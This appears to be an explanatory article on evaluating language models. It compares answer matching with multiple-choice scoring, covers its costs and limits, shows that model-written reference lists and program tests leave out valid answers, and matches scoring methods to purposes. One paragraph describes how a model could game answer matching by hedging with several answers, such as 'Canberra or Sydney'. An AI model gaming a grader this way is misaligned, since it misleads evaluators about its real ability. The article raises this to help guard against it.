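Across 17 models, the automatic part cost about as much as an ordinary multiple-choice test in which models write out their reasoning when DeepSeek-V3 was the matching model, and it could cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The matching model adds little to the cost, and all the tested models wrote shorter responses when they saw no options.

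One physics question shows why options can lengthen a response. It asks for the total change in entropy when some nitrogen expands, and the official answer is 0. Gemma 3 27B calculated about 2.89 joules per kelvin both with and without the options. It stopped there when it had no options, but otherwise went on to look for the closest one and chose 3.2. Other models given options solved such questions again or checked the options one by one.

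Likelihood scoring is cheaper than either method in this cost comparison. The savings can matter more than realism when a developer tests a base model hundreds of times, but usually not when the model is a finished chatbot.

### What answer matching can't grade

Filtering affects some subjects, such as law, more than others, so a company testing a legal assistant could lose many of the questions it needs most. Chandak and colleagues suggest rewriting questions to make them more specific, or writing new ones for this format. SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, takes the second approach. Its question writers were asked for questions with a single short answer that won't change over time.

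Matching is also unsuitable for many tasks with no single right answer, such as translation and summarising. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a model could grade these against detailed criteria, and that running code is a better way to check it. Some answers are easier to check directly than to compare with a reference. For example, if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop, but the reference shows only one of many correct networks.

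A model could also learn to exploit the matching rules. The instructions allow an answer to contain more information than the reference, including other correct answers. A model that replied "Canberra or Sydney" might get credit, because the reply includes the reference and the matching model has instructions not to assess whether the reply is correct. Chandak and colleagues did not test this kind of deliberate gaming. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that doing well only under answer matching would raise suspicion.

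### Correct answers missing from the reference

If a question has several correct answers, a benchmark could list them all and accept any of them. Having language models write these lists would save human effort, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026) found that models tend to leave out valid answers.

In the clearest experiment, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fitted. A program could check every answer. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a model includes every right answer and no wrong ones.

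| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap because a model can apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the list. Most questions with several good answers, such as "What is another word for happy?", have no such rule, and the study did not test whether reasoning helps a model list their answers.

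Tests for computer programs work like a list of correct answers, because they determine which programs count as correct. When Qwen2.5 models wrote tests for HumanEval problems, the tests rejected at least 94% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Many of the tests expected the wrong output. Reasoning raised the share of correct programs accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 49% to 79%, but did not help GPT-5.1.

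Having a model review a list doesn't reliably solve the problem. The researchers took lists of synonyms and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones. Qwen2.5 14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. Missing words are harder to catch because the model has to generate them itself, while the wrong words are already on the list. GPT-5.1 seemed better at restoring words, recovering 64% of those missing from lists in the experiment with 15 words and a rule. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete, so many of its successes may have come from a general tendency to add words.

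The same pattern appeared in 43,227 scored items from a deployed system, where omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by about ten to one. This ratio depends on other models' judgements, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

One remedy is to test the reference against known correct answers. When the researchers discarded every set of program tests that rejected a known correct program, the rate at which tests rejected other correct programs fell from 58–92% to about 5% or less. But only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. For Qwen2.5 14B, replacing the wrong expected outputs with the known correct program's outputs raised the share of usable sets from 21% to 69%.

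For written answers, a person can review those that the matching model rejected. A correct answer missing from the reference is hard to notice by reading the list, but much easier to recognise once a model has given it. The person can then add it to the reference and regrade all the models, which is fairer than correcting only the score of the model that gave it.

### Matching the score to the purpose

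| Purpose | Suitable scoring | What the score does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a small base model during training | Cloze format with worked examples, using both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer | Whether the measured progress matters for later abilities |
| Comparing weak and strong base models | Cloze and lettered formats, with both scores published | How much of a difference comes from skill with the format |
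| Estimating written performance between full tests | Cloze format with distractors, checked regularly against written answers | The exact written score, or the effect of training on more questions and answers |
| Finding out what a model's probabilities encode | Likelihoods of texts that differ in one respect | What the model would answer if asked, or whether a plausible text is true |
| Choosing a model to rank existing texts | The same likelihood score that the product will use | How well the model writes |
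| Measuring short answers that users will get | Free-form answers with answer matching and a human audit | Performance on the questions that filtering removed |
| Measuring summaries, translations or programs | Detailed grading criteria, or running the program | Qualities that the criteria or tests leave out |
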